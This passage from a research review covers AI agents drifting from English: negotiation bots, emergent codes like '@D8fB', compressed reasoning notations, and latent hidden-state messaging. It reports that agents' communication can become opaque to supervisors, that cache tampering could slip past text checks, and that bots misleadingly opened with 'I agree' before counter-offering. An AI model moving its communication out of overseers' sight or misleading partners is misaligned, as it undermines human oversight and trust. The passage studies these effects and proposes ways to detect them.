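R = γ^(T − t) (r − μ),

where r is the agent's score in that negotiation, μ its recent average, T the length of the conversation and t the word's position in it. If R is positive, the word becomes more likely in similar situations. With γ at 0.95, an agent that scores 8 points against an average of 6 gives its last word a credit of 2, and a word ten places earlier a credit of 1.2.

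The training formula does not depend on whether a word makes sense in English. If a garbled phrase happens to come before a good deal, training reinforces it, and a partner that is also learning can adapt to the new usage. When Lewis and colleagues updated both agents, the agents' language diverged from human language.

The researchers made two changes. They trained only one agent and used the model that imitated people as its fixed partner, so messages had to work on a listener that had learned only human-like English. (Milli and colleagues used a fixed student for much the same reason.) They also followed every four reward updates with one update on the human negotiations. Afterwards, the agent predicted people's messages almost as well as before. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words it chooses between at each step, rose from 5.47 to 5.86.

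They also tried rollouts, a method that plans ahead. The agent drafts ten messages, simulates five possible endings of the conversation for each, and sends the one with the best average result. The table shows average scores on new negotiations, with a failure to agree counted as zero.

| Agent | Score with the imitation model | Score with people | Deals reached with people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
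| Imitation only | 5.4 | 4.7 | 77% |
| Reward training | 7.1 | 4.3 | 67% |
| Imitation and rollouts | 7.3 | 5.2 | 72% |
| Reward training and rollouts | 8.3 | 4.6 | 57% |

Reward training raised the agents' scores by 1.7 points with the imitation model they practiced against but lowered them by 0.4 with people. One reason is that the agents often rephrased the same demand every turn, which worked better on the model than on people, who tended to walk away. Training with a fixed partner can therefore preserve an agent's English while teaching it tactics that suit only that partner. Rollouts with the imitation model did best with people. They don't change how the agent writes, only which of its sentences it sends.

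Lewis and colleagues reported no scores for the pairs of agents whose language had diverged from English, so the experiment doesn't show whether the divergence helped those agents bargain better.

When the bots began leaving human language, the researchers changed the training and carried on. Early press coverage got this mostly right. The World Economic Forum's *A Facebook chatbot recently created its own non-human language* (2017) reported in June that the researchers had adjusted their model for this reason. By the end of July, many news outlets were reporting that Facebook had shut the agents down, in some versions because the researchers had panicked. The stories usually included a transcript in which one agent repeated "to me" several times in a row. Dhruv Batra, one of the paper's authors, objected publicly that changing the settings of an experiment isn't the same as shutting down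 an AI.

Batra suggested to the magazine *Fast Company* that an agent might repeat a word five times to ask for five of an item. If so, the agents were using arbitrary labels for a familiar idea, and a short dictionary would have made the code readable. Some of the people in the experiment by Kouwenhoven and colleagues marked number in the same way. But Batra's explanation was only a suggestion, and the agents' repetitions may have carried no information.

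### Remedies for language drift

Between 2019 and 2020, three groups tested ways to prevent this drift in small networks.

*On the Interaction between Supervision and Self-Play in Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) studied the Facebook team's mixture of imitation and reward in a signalling game with symbols and a referential game with photographs and English descriptions. Agents that learned from human data and then trained for reward did better than agents that invented a code and then learned the human language. Training a population of agents instead of a single pair improved the results further.

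In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) turned translation into a communication game. One agent reads a French sentence and writes an English one, and the other translates the English into German. The reward depends only on the German. Both agents began with ordinary translation training, so the first agent started out writing real English. When they were then trained on the reward alone, its messages moved sharply away from English.

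The researchers then added a term that rewards messages to which an English language model assigns high probability. This term favours fluent messages, even if they are false. If the two agents swap the words "dog" and "cat", the English is still fluent and the German translation is still correct, but anyone reading the English is misled. The researchers therefore added a second term that rewards messages matching the picture the sentence described. Using both terms gave the best results, and the agents kept English grammar while conveying the intended meaning more accurately. Pictures can correct only the kinds of meaning they show, so they would do little for words such as "probably" or "agreed".

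Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, used no such extra terms. Their method repeats a cycle:

1. Start with a student agent that has learned from human text.
2. Copy it to make a teacher, and train the teacher on the task for reward.
3. Have the teacher produce a set of example messages.
4. Train the student to imitate those examples.
5. Make a new teacher from the improved student, and repeat.

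The student picks up what the teacher has learned about the task, but it trains only briefly, on a sample of the teacher's messages. It is therefore less likely to copy the teacher's irregular habits, as the theory of iterated learning would predict. The method reduced drift and improved task success in a simple signalling game and in the translation game.

In follow-up work later in 2020, the same group found a weakness in each of the two main approaches. Training that mixed imitation with reward could collapse in its late stages, while the student–teacher cycle left agents worse at predicting real human text. Combining the approaches reduced both problems.

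In the translation game, agents that stayed closer to English also did better at the task, much as LangGround's agents did better when they imitated English messages. But these agents were weak enough that any extra guidance could have helped them a lot. The remedies all work by controlling how training changes a network, so they can't stop two language models that have already been trained from agreeing on a code in conversation, which is how the more recent examples arose.

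### GlossoGen

*GlossoGen* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform for watching language-model agents develop new ways of communicating. Simon Kirby, the linguist whose work on iterated learning came up earlier, is a co-author. The main scenario, SaveVeyru, concerns a Veyru, a cube-shaped alien that produces sounds and colours. The researchers explain in *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (Schmidt Sciences, 2026) that the Veyru falls ill on Earth. The stranger with it knows nothing about Veyru medicine, and the doctor who does can't see the patient. The stranger has to report the symptoms, the doctor has to reply with a treatment, and the stranger then has to report how the patient responded.

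The Veyru gets worse if the agents take too long to communicate. This penalizes messages in every round, as λ does in the formula for a task-optimal protocol. In another scenario, based on a spot-the-difference puzzle, the agents also developed their own language.

*AI agents can develop languages humans can't understand* (2026), a news report on the project, describes an experiment in which the agents began in plain English. Over several rounds, they shortened one instruction from a full sentence to "@D8fB". The string means nothing in English, but the other agent understood it and acted on it. Nobody had told the agents to use a code, and they had no reason to hide what they were saying.

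Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that the new languages were compositional and "morphologically productive", meaning that agents could build new words from reusable parts, as English speakers do with "un-" and "-able". In an invented reading of the example, D8 is a treatment, f is the place and B is the strength of the dose. An agent that knew the system could then ask for the same treatment somewhere else by changing one letter, and its partner would understand a string it had never seen. In other small games, language-model agents often relied on lookup tables, which lack these reusable parts.

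A five-character message such as "@D8fB" may save less than it seems to, because a common English word is usually one token, while an unusual string of letters and digits often takes several. The message is certainly shorter than a full sentence, but it may save nothing over two or three well-chosen English words, depending on whether time is counted in characters, tokens or messages.

### Three conditions for a new language

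The agents developed a new language only when they were under pressure to communicate efficiently, had time between rounds to discuss what had gone wrong, and ran on the most capable models.

The need for pressure fits the theory. When messages carry no penalty, plain English scores as well as any other perfect code, so agents that already share it have no reason to leave it, unlike the small networks described earlier, which start with no language and have to settle on something. Pressure doesn't seem necessary for new words, though. *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems* (Baronchelli, 2026) describes a long-running simulated society in which agents took to calling independent reviewers "cold hands" without any instruction or reward for coining terms.

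The researchers call this time to talk a "postmortem". It spares the agents the main difficulty of RIAL's trial and error, in which a sender may drop a useful message before the receiver has learned to read it. Agents that can discuss the last round can agree on what a shorter message will mean. If they hold this discussion in English, people can also use the record of it as a dictionary for the code.

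*SANZARU* (Li, An and Du, 2026) suggests how much can go wrong without such a discussion stage. In the experiment, teams of three language-model agents try to defuse a bomb by cutting the right wire. One agent can see the bomb and speak but can't hear. A second holds the manual but can communicate only with 42 hand symbols. The third can hear and cut wires but can't see. The team has one attempt at each puzzle, with 8 to 24 rounds and no memory of earlier puzzles. The hand symbols have no agreed meanings at the start, so the agents have to create a code while using it.

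Seven models succeeded in 49 percent of 1,512 attempts, and individual models averaged between 20 and 86 percent. Li, An and Du attributed about 60 percent of the 771 failures to communication. Some teams never gave the symbols a meaning. Others had a code but misread it. In the paper's illustration, the agent with the manual signs "wire 3" and its teammate takes the sign for "yes". Still others had a code that worked but took too many rounds.

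Most of the difficulty came from teamwork. A single GPT-5.6-Luna agent with all the information and the wire cutters solved 90 percent of the puzzles, while a team of three solved 41 percent. Hints about setting up a code, including that a sign has no meaning until the team assigns it one, didn't help this model.

The third condition, capable models, applies to inventing a language without being asked. The older GPT-4o produced a workable code when Carmeli and colleagues told it to devise one, so a weaker model may be able to produce a code on request that it would not develop unprompted.

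### How the new languages spread

Once a language existed, it was much easier for other agents to start using it. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that new agents could learn the language by seeing it in use, without lessons or a dictionary, and that they took an active part in learning it. Weaker models, which couldn't have invented the language, learned it too.

This makes it risky to judge a model by testing it only with copies of itself. A model that always keeps to English in such a test might still adopt an opaque code on a team with a stronger model. The code also works with new partners, unlike most of the small-network codes.

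Stengel-Eskin and colleagues conclude that language models have the potential for cumulative cultural evolution, previously seen only in humans, in which each generation builds on what earlier ones worked out. But passing a language on doesn't always improve it. In *Searching for Structure* (2024), language models learned and used artificial languages that had no structure at first. The languages became more structured, and passing them from one generation of agents to the next made them easier to learn but could also degrade the vocabulary. If several things come to share a word, there are fewer words to learn, but the word no longer shows which thing is meant.

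New agents learn these languages easily from use, which is possible only if the languages have regular patterns and the agents can grasp the ideas behind them. The main obstacle for a human reader may therefore be arbitrary labels and extreme abbreviation, not concepts that people lack. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues call the languages incomprehensible to humans, and they plainly are to someone who sees "@D8fB" without having seen the earlier rounds. But a supervisor who followed the agents from the first round, as a new agent can, might understand messages that an auditor who samples only a few could not.

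However, weaker language models are a poor guide to how easily people would learn the code, because a model can process hundreds of past messages at once and shares much of its training with the models that invented it.

### Notations that researchers evolve on purpose

Pei, Huang and Wang (2026), in *When LLMs Develop Languages*, told models to move away from English, whereas the agents in GlossoGen did so without instruction. Language models usually solve hard problems by writing out their reasoning in English (chain-of-thought), which can take a lot of tokens. Pei and colleagues had models invent compact notations for this reasoning and kept the ones that worked.

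Each notation is written down on a "card", which lists its symbols, its grammar, the rules for using it and the step of reasoning that each symbol stands for. The researchers never edit the cards. The selection works as follows:

1. They split a set of practice questions into groups and show a model a few dozen questions with answers from the first group. They ask it to invent a notation that uses as few tokens as possible without harming its reasoning. Repeating this with different examples gives a varied pool.
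2. The model answers the second group of questions in each notation, and the program records whether each answer is right and how many tokens it took.
3. For each question, the program discards the wrong answers and prefers the shortest of the right ones.
4. The model sees these answers along with the cards they came from. It revises or combines the cards, keeping what worked and removing redundant symbols and unclear rules.
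5. The best notations go through to the next generation unchanged, so that a bad revision can't lose them.
6. The cycle repeats with the next group of questions until results on a separate set stop improving.

Suppose one notation gives the right answer in 40 tokens, another gives it in 90, and a third gives a wrong answer in 15. The program keeps the first because it checks correctness before length. Checking length first would favour notations too short to reason in.

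For each new question, the model first reads short descriptions of the notations and chooses whether to answer in one notation, answer in several and combine the results, or work in rounds, with the answers in one notation becoming the input for the next. Harder questions usually get more rounds.

On seven sets of questions, including mathematics, science and general knowledge, models using the method generated between a sixth and a third as many tokens as they did with standard chain-of-thought, with similar accuracy. Pei and colleagues tested several open models, including Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1.

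The main figure includes every token the model writes, even those spent choosing a notation, but not the tokens it reads. The model has to read a card before using it. Suppose English reasoning takes 600 tokens, a notation reduces this to 150, and the card is 400 tokens long. If all tokens cost the same, the total falls only from 600 to 550. If the system stores the card and rereads it at a tenth of the price, the total falls to the equivalent of 190. Pei and colleagues argue that writing usually takes up most of the time on long answers and that many questions can share one stored card. They also report a separate measure that accounts for stored text. The saving is therefore most reliable for a system that answers many similar questions.

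The comparison with standard chain-of-thought also overstates the benefit of leaving English. Ordinary chain-of-thought is wordy, and asking for brief English would save some of the same tokens. Pei and colleagues' system did balance accuracy and token use better than other methods of shortening the reasoning. But it also chooses a method to suit each question, which could help in any language. A fairer test of how much readability reduces efficiency would let the same system choose among terse English styles.

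The agents here have less to agree on than those in GlossoGen. Each "agent" is a fresh run of the model that proposes and improves notations using its own examples. The same model then writes and reads the notation, with the card in its context both times. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about how well such a notation would work between different models or after a misunderstanding.

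According to the paper's lay summary, the notations serve the models "without caring about human readability". The labels are arbitrary and the messages heavily abbreviated, but each notation comes with a glossary, and some notations are close to ordinary language. A person with the glossary could probably follow much of the reasoning, though slowly. Steps the notation omits are harder to recover, because the glossary explains only the symbols that are there.

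### A new language or English in code

Some teams in the bomb experiment used Morse code, while others encoded the whole manual in hand symbols. These protocols can look strange, but they only encode English, and anyone with the key can recover it. A new language in a stronger sense would have its own categories or its own ways of combining them, so a key would not be enough to understand it.

Properties that researchers often report don't distinguish a new language from a code for English. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that the agents' languages departed from the English that the models had learned to expect, but any cipher would do the same. Reusable parts aren't evidence of a new language either, because a code for English would inherit them from English. For example, the attribute code for the eight objects is fully compositional, but it only renames six English adjectives.

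The origin of "@D8fB" suggests a code for English, since it replaced an English instruction and so must at first have had an English translation. If the agents kept using its parts for things that English also has words for, it remained a shorthand. But its parts may have come to stand for combinations that mattered only for this task, such as a group of symptoms that share a treatment but nothing else. A reader would then need to learn a new concept as well as a new label. One way to find out would be to write a dictionary from the early rounds and test how well it translates the later ones. Constant accuracy would indicate a code for English, and a steady decline would mean that the meanings had changed.

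The evolved notations are closer to code, because the model that invents a notation also has to explain each symbol in writing. Pei and colleagues claim that models can generate, select and share such protocols without people designing them, not that the notations are free of human influence.

Agents can also drift by using English words in new ways. Facebook's strongest agents often began a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer, which their human partners found frustrating. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the agents learned this from human negotiations, where messages that began this way usually came at the end and rarely met with further argument. Starting with "I agree" therefore seemed a good way to get an offer accepted. A search for strange words would have missed this, and someone skimming the conversation could have thought the two sides had made a deal.

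## Language models that exchange internal states instead of text

The agents that moved away from English still exchanged strings of characters, which a supervisor could record, search and perhaps translate. Language models can also skip text and pass one another the numbers they compute while reading and writing. Researchers call this latent communication. It is a form of neuralese, a loose name for reasoning or messages carried in a network's internal numbers instead of words. Supporters of latent communication argue that writing a message out takes time and loses much of what the sender has computed.

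### Hidden states and key-value caches

A language model turns each token it reads into a list of numbers called an embedding. The list passes through a stack of layers, and each layer revises it using what the model has computed for earlier tokens. Each layer's output is the token's hidden state at that layer. To write, the model uses the latest token's final hidden state to assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary, then picks a token using those probabilities and adds it to the text.

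Layers draw on earlier tokens through a step called attention. At each layer, the model computes a key and a value from every token's hidden state. The key affects how strongly later tokens draw on this one, and the value is what they receive. A later token has a query, q, and collects the mixture

Σ wᵢvᵢ, with wᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ/√d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ/√d),

where kᵢ and vᵢ are the key and value of token i, and d is the length of a key. If two tokens have scores (q·k/√d) of 2 and 1, the first supplies 73 percent of the mixture and the second 27 percent.

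The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the model writes, so it stores them instead of computing them again. This store, called the key-value cache, can be very large. *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* (Deng, Liu and Zhu, 2026) uses Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model that stores 14,336 numbers per token (256 for the key and 256 for the value at each of 28 layers). At 16 bits per number, the cache for a 1,000-token text takes about 29 megabytes, while the text itself takes a few kilobytes.

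### Handing the states over

The simplest method passes a single hidden state. Ramesh and Li introduced it in *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents* (2025), and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of latent communication, describes how it works:

1. Each model processes its own prompt up to a chosen middle layer, such as layer 16 of 32.
2. The sender passes on the hidden state of its last token at that layer.
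3. The receiver combines this with the hidden state of its own last token, for example by adding the two lists number by number.
4. The receiver runs its remaining layers on the result and writes its answer.

The sender writes nothing, and neither model needs extra training.

Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, pass on a whole cache, and their method works between different models:

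1. The sender and receiver read the same question, and each builds its own cache.
2. The program matches up the two models' tokens, because models split text differently, and their layers, starting from the last.
3. At each layer, a small network called a fuser takes both caches and computes an adjustment.
4. A gate determines whether to add that layer's adjustment to the receiver's cache.
5. The receiver writes its answer from the adjusted cache.

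Fu and colleagues left both language models unchanged and trained only the fusers and gates, on 500,000 general examples. When they replaced the receiver's cache, accuracy averaged 21 percent, below the 25 percent expected from guessing on four-choice questions. Adding to the cache instead raised the average to 45 percent, and including the gates raised it to 48 percent.

In LatentMAS, the method that Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, developed, the agents also do their reasoning in hidden states. In one arrangement, copies of a model take the roles of planner, critic, refiner and solver:

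1. The planner reads the question and its instructions.
2. Instead of picking a token, it takes its final hidden state and feeds this back in as the next input.
3. It repeats this some 40 to 80 times, and its cache grows with each step.
4. It hands the entire cache to the critic, which places it before its own.
5. The critic and refiner do the same, and the solver writes the answer in text.

Hidden states are quite different from the embeddings a model takes as input, so LatentMAS first multiplies each hidden state by a fixed matrix that makes it more like an input embedding. It calculates the matrix from the model's own embedding tables, so the method needs no training.

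### What a message can hold and what it adds

A token from a vocabulary of 150,000 carries at most log₂ 150,000, or about 17 bits. A hidden state of 4,096 sixteen-bit numbers can hold 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits, about as much as 3,800 tokens. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, note that people speak at about 39 bits per second in all 17 languages that researchers have measured, and argue that two machines have no reason to use a code made for human listeners.

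Zou and colleagues' own estimate is lower. They calculate that one latent step can be worth about 377 tokens in a model with 4,096 numbers per hidden state. That figure follows if each number can take only three distinguishable values (4,096 × log₂ 3 ÷ 17.2), instead of the 65,536 that sixteen bits allow.

Both figures are upper limits, and a message may carry far less information. A model computes its hidden states from its input, so unless it makes random choices, they can't contain more information than the input did. Suppose two copies of a model have read the same 100-token question. The question contains at most 1,720 bits, and the receiver could compute the sender's hidden states itself. The message therefore adds no information, however large it is, though it may save computing time. If the sender also had its own instructions, the message can add only the information in those instructions.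 A message can add more if the sender has a private document or was trained differently.

The receiver also has to respond differently to different messages. The 65,536-bit figure counts every setting of every number as a separate message, but most of the tiny differences between settings would not change the receiver's answer. Many tasks also need very little information. The answer to a four-choice question takes two bits, which fit easily into one token.

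### Results and the text they were compared with

Ramesh and Li's method improved accuracy by up to 27 percent over natural-language messages, according to Liu. Fu and colleagues tested their method on four sets of multiple-choice questions, covering general knowledge, science and a Chinese-language exam. The table gives average accuracy with Qwen3-0.6B as the receiver and, unless stated otherwise, Qwen2.5-0.5B as the sender.

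| System | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Receiver alone | 37.0% |
| Receiver alone, after extra training | 41.5% |
| Sender alone | 41.6% |
| Receiver reads the sender's written analysis | 42.6% |
| Cache-to-Cache, sender is a copy of the receiver | 46.4% |
| Cache-to-Cache, different sender | 48.0% |

On the general-knowledge questions, Cache-to-Cache took 0.4 seconds per question, while exchanging text took 1.6 seconds. The sender spent 1.3 of those 1.6 seconds writing about 80 tokens.

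The text baseline was fairly weak because neither the sender, which wrote an analysis, nor the receiver, which read it, had been trained to do this, whereas the fusers had been trained on 500,000 examples. Using a copy of the receiver as the sender still produced 9.5 of the 11 points that Cache-to-Cache added, even though the copy knows nothing the receiver doesn't. Fu and colleagues attribute the rest to the different sender's complementary understanding of the question.

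Zou and colleagues tested LatentMAS on nine benchmarks in mathematics, science, medicine, common sense and programming. They compared it with a single model and with agents that had the same roles but communicated in text. In the hierarchical arrangement, three specialists work separately and a fourth agent combines their results.

| Arrangement | Accuracy over single model | Accuracy over text agents | Speed against text agents | Output tokens against text agents |
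| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sequential | +14.6% | +2.8% | 4 times | −70.8% |
| Hierarchical | +13.3% | +4.6% | 4.3 times | −83.7% |

The LatentMAS paper's headline accuracy gain of "up to 14.6%" is over one model working alone, and text agents achieved most of it too. The accuracy figures also seem to be relative increases. In the 24 sequential comparisons with Qwen3 models, the average gain works out at 7.7 percentage points over a single model and 1.5 over text agents. LatentMAS beat the text agents in 18 comparisons, tied in two and lost in four.

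The speed and token figures compare LatentMAS with text agents that passed on their full written reasoning. Zou and colleagues didn't compare it with text agents that sent short summaries, which would have been a harder test. A latent step takes roughly as much computation as writing a token, so LatentMAS is faster mainly because its agents take dozens of steps where the text agents write hundreds or thousands of tokens. A single model was faster than LatentMAS in 21 of the 24 comparisons.

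A limit on output length may also have lowered the baselines' scores. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the 8-billion-parameter model working alone wrote an average of 1,280 tokens, with a limit of 2,048. Some of its longer solutions were probably cut off before they reached an answer.

Sending a cache also takes time when the agents run on separate machines. Liu gives a break-even rule:

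t_saved > t_setup + S/B + t_align + t_inject,

where S is the size of the message, B the speed of the connection, and the other terms on the right are the times needed to set up the transfer, translate the states and insert them. The 29-megabyte cache described earlier takes 0.23 seconds to send at one gigabit per second, which is well worth it to avoid 1.3 seconds of writing. At 100 megabits per second it takes 2.3 seconds, and text would be faster.

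### Whether the receiver uses the content

Lowe and colleagues had found small agents whose messages carried information that their partners ignored. Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, looked for the same problem in LatentMAS. They gave the receiver the message for the question it was answering, a message of similar length for another question from the same test, or no message. If A is accuracy, then

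A(right) − A(none) = [A(other) − A(none)] + [A(right) − A(other)].

The first bracket measures the effect of having any message, and the second measures the effect of the message's content. The table gives both in percentage points for Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. ARC-Challenge contains school science questions, and MATH-500 contains competition mathematics problems.

| Test and model | Total effect | Any message | Content |
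| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K, 4B | −1.0 | −6.2 | +5.2 |
| GSM8K, 8B | +1.7 | +4.0 | −2.3 |
| ARC-Challenge, 4B | −0.6 | −3.0 | +2.3 |
| ARC-Challenge, 8B | 0.0 | −1.6 | +1.6 |
| MATH-500, 4B | +15.0 | +8.3 | +6.7 |
| MATH-500, 8B | +10.0 | +8.1 | +1.9 |

On GSM8K, the message had two real effects on the smaller model that cancelled out, so it seemed to make almost no difference. On MATH-500, more than half of the smaller model's gain and four-fifths of the larger one's remained when the message was about a different problem. This may be because any message makes the receiver finish sooner, which would help because these tests also had a 2,048-token limit.

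Zhang and Emu used only 40 to 100 questions per row, so the estimates are rough. The smaller model's content effects on GSM8K and MATH-500 are distinguishable from zero, but the larger model's content effect on MATH-500 is not.

They also replaced the sender's message with one the receiver had generated itself, using the same amount of computation. For the larger model on MATH-500, accuracy was 10 points higher with the sender's message than with the receiver's own, with a plausible range of 2.5 to 20. For the smaller model on GSM8K, it was 2 points lower, which could be chance. A second agent therefore sometimes contributes something that extra computation doesn't, but an overall accuracy score can't show when this happens.

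Wu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Draft-KV*, ran a similar test on LatentMAS and Cache-to-Cache and found that the receiver used the message's content even less. Across five combinations of method and benchmark, the systems scored up to 15.4 points higher than the receiver alone, but substituting a message from another question never lowered the score by more than 0.6 points. Wu and colleagues also trained new Cache-to-Cache fusers, in case the published one was unusual. In 13 of 20 comparisons, they detected no difference in score between the right message and the wrong one, and in the other seven the difference was at most a few points.

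A better sender hardly helped either. When Wu and colleagues increased the sender's size from 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters, its own accuracy rose by 29.9 points, but the Cache-to-Cache system's accuracy rose by only 3.5. This fits Fu and colleagues' finding that using a copy of the receiver as the sender works nearly as well as using a different model. The fusers seem to act mostly as an extra trained part of the receiver.

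Other methods do pass on content that the receiver uses. In Draft-KV, the sender writes an answer to the question, then sends the keys and values it computed while writing. A small trained network converts these into a separate memory for the receiver. During training, the receiver first learns to reproduce text from the sender's states alone, then to answer questions. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) uses diffusion models, which repeatedly refine a whole passage instead of writing it token by token. In one synthetic task, replacing a fact in the sender's input changed the receiver's answer 89 percent of the time.

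The next table compares accuracy with no message, the right message and a message from another question. HotpotQA requires evidence from several passages, and Wu and colleagues divided the evidence between the two models.

| Method and test | No message | Right message | Another question's message |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cache-to-Cache, ARC-Challenge | 39.1% | 54.5% | 54.1% |
| Draft-KV, general knowledge | 37.5% | 78.0% | 36.4% |
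| Draft-KV, HotpotQA | 32.3% | 42.5% | 15.1% |
| Diffusion agents, science questions | 72.6% | 80.8% | 46.8% |

The value of the sent states depends on what the sender did before sending them. One version of Draft-KV sent the states from reading the question instead of those from writing the answer. The receiver had already read the question, and the content of these states added only 0.1 points on the general-knowledge test.

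But Draft-KV loses much of the promised speedup because the sender has to write out its answer first. This leaves a draft that a person could read, though the internal states may convey more than the draft. Much of the receiver's improvement came from adopting the stronger sender's answers. On the general-knowledge questions, the 8-billion-parameter sender scored 75.0 percent alone, and the small receiver scored 72.1 percent when it read the draft as text.

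Across 35 comparisons in which both models saw the same question, Draft-KV beat text by an average of 5.9 points. However, only the latent system was trained to use the messages, as in Fu and colleagues' test. Deng and colleagues cite a controlled study by Wenzel in which latent messages matched text but never beat it.

### Which models can read one another's states

LatentMAS passes a cache between agents without translating it, so all its agents run the same model. *Agent Primitives* (2026), which also joins caches, assumes that the agents share parameters and a positional encoding method.

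Deng and colleagues measured how similar two models have to be for one to use the other's cache. Their receiver read a passage with the answer blanked out, while the sender read the full passage. The receiver answered 18 percent of questions correctly without help and 66.5 percent when it saw the full passage. When the researchers let it attend to the sender's cache alongside its own, it scored 55.5 percent with no training and 69.5 percent with a small trained adapter. The adapter score was statistically tied with the full-passage score.

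When Deng and colleagues replaced the receiver's own keys with the most similar keys that the same model had produced in other contexts, the receiver got every question wrong. They attribute this to keys competing for attention weight, so that a slight change can alter which token gets the most. Hidden states tolerate replacement much better because the model uses them before that competition. But the program had to know exactly where in the passage the missing fact belonged, which a working agent wouldn't.

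The researchers then trained one adapter on the receiver's own states and tried it with other versions of the same base model. The receiver had access to four caches, only one of which came from the passage with the answer. The table shows the gain over the best control without the answer.

| Sender | Similarity of its cache to the receiver's (cosine) | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The receiver's own model | 1 | 31 points |
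| Version trained to follow instructions | 0.9994 | 32.5 points |
| Version trained for programming | 0.9933 | 3 points |
| Version trained for mathematics | 0.9810 | −0.5 points |

The last two results could be due to chance. Extra training in programming was therefore enough to make one model's cache useless to a closely related model, even though both split text the same way. A sender from another family, GPT-Neo, gave the receiver no usable information with or without an adapter.

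Trained translators can connect models from different families. Fu and colleagues linked Qwen models with Llama and Gemma models, and *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) reports a translator from Mistral to Qwen that beat text on three benchmarks similar to its training data. In tests where the receiver lacked the sender's context, the same method beat both text and Cache-to-Cache in 33 of 36 combinations of Qwen3 models and tasks.

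However, each sender-receiver pair usually needs its own translator, so ten models that all send to one another would need 90. *Latent Cache Flow* (Rossi, Raghunath and Wu, 2026) puts the size of a Cache-to-Cache translator at 956 megabytes, so 90 would take up about 86 gigabytes. In early experiments, the paper's translator needed only 13 megabytes and could be more accurate. It can also send a summary of what the receiver hasn't seen, while Cache-to-Cache requires both models to have read the same text. When the models had read different texts, it was 8.5 times as fast as written messages.

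A new partner that reads English can immediately join a team of agents that communicate in text, but a team that exchanges hidden states must first build a translator for the newcomer. Liu adds that passing hidden states requires access to both models' internals, which rules out models offered only through a text interface.

### HyLaT's mixed messages

*HyLaT* (Mou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides each message between vectors and text. An agent first produces six vectors by feeding its hidden states back in, as in LatentMAS, and then writes its conclusion as a short text such as "My answer is A". The vectors are meant to carry the explanation.

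Training has two stages. In the first, the model answers the same question twice, once after writing a full explanation and once with the six vectors in its place. One term in the training objective rewards correct answers after the vectors. Another pulls the model's hidden states just before that answer towards those at the same point after the written explanation. The second stage trains the model on conversations in which it also receives vectors from other agents.

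Mou and colleagues tested teams of three agents that debated multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions for two rounds. All used Llama-3.2-1B, a small model. Two of the comparison systems had the same training data as HyLaT. One communicated entirely in text, and the other used only vectors until the final round. The table gives averages over eight question sets.

| Communication | Accuracy | Tokens per question | Seconds per question |
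| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English, no training | 49.5% | 1,248 | 13.2 |
| Text, with training | 58.4% | 505 | 5.5 |
| HyLaT | 57.8% | 72 | 1.5 |
| Vectors until the last round, with training | 56.2% | 57 | 0.7 |

Training alone cut the text agents' token use by 60 percent and raised their accuracy by nine points. The field's common comparisons with untrained text agents can therefore greatly exaggerate the benefit of replacing text. Compared with the trained text agents, HyLaT used one-seventh of the tokens and about a quarter of the time, and was 0.6 points less accurate. This is a fairer estimate of the extra tokens and time that readable explanations require, at least for a small model answering short questions, although the text agents weren't trained to be as brief as possible.

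HyLaT's text shows each agent's conclusions but not the reasoning behind them. If an agent answers A in the first round and B in the second, an observer can see the new answer but not the argument that led to it. The training objective rewards vectors that lead to the right answer, but it does not require the text to summarise them. The vectors could also carry a mistaken assumption or an irrelevant association that influences the other agents, and someone would have to decode them to find out what they contain.

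A test like Zhang and Emu's could at least measure how much the text leaves out. Researchers could keep an agent's written answer the same, replace its vectors with those from another question, and see how much the other agents' answers change. The more they change, the more of the agents' influence on one another is hidden from someone who reads only the text.

The gap between the channels also creates a security problem. Liu describes work by Brito and Baquero in which checks on visible text could miss tampering with the caches the agents exchanged. Integrity checks on the transmitted data could catch such tampering, but they can't detect a harmful message the sender itself produced.

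## Translating an opaque protocol after training

If people could reliably translate an opaque code, agents could keep using it while an overseer read the translation, and training would not have to sacrifice task performance for readability. But nobody speaks both English and the agents' code, so there are no example translations to learn from.

### Matching beliefs

*Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017) treats a message and an English phrase as equivalent if they lead a listener to the same beliefs about the speaker's situation. The method needs records of agents playing a game and of people describing the same kinds of situation, but nobody has to match messages with phrases.

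Let a be the speaker's situation, b what the listener can already see, and p(z | a) how often the speaker sends message z in situation a. After receiving z, the listener's belief is

β(a | z, b) = p(z | a) p(a, b) / Σ p(z | a′) p(a′, b),

where the sum runs over all possible situations a′. The best translation of z is the phrase w with the lowest value of

q(z, w) = E[Σ β(a | z, b) log(β(a | z, b) / β(a | w, b))].

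The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the same measure used to keep Diplodocus close to human play. E is the average over the situations in which speakers would use z and w.

The letter m comes first in some messages of both the attribute code and the mixed code for the eight objects. In this example, a listener sees only this letter and wants a one-word translation. People sometimes misuse words, so someone who hears "large" gives each large object a probability of 22.5 percent and each small one 2.5 percent. In the attribute code, each large object has a probability of 25 percent when the message starts with m, so "large" scores log₂(25/22.5), or 0.15 bits. Lower scores are better, and the table gives the scores for other words.

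| Translation of m | Attribute code | Mixed code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "large" | 0.15 | 1.74 |
| "small" | 3.32 | 1.74 |
| "red", "blue", "round" or "square" | 1.74 | 1.74 |
| no translation | 1.00 | 1.00 |

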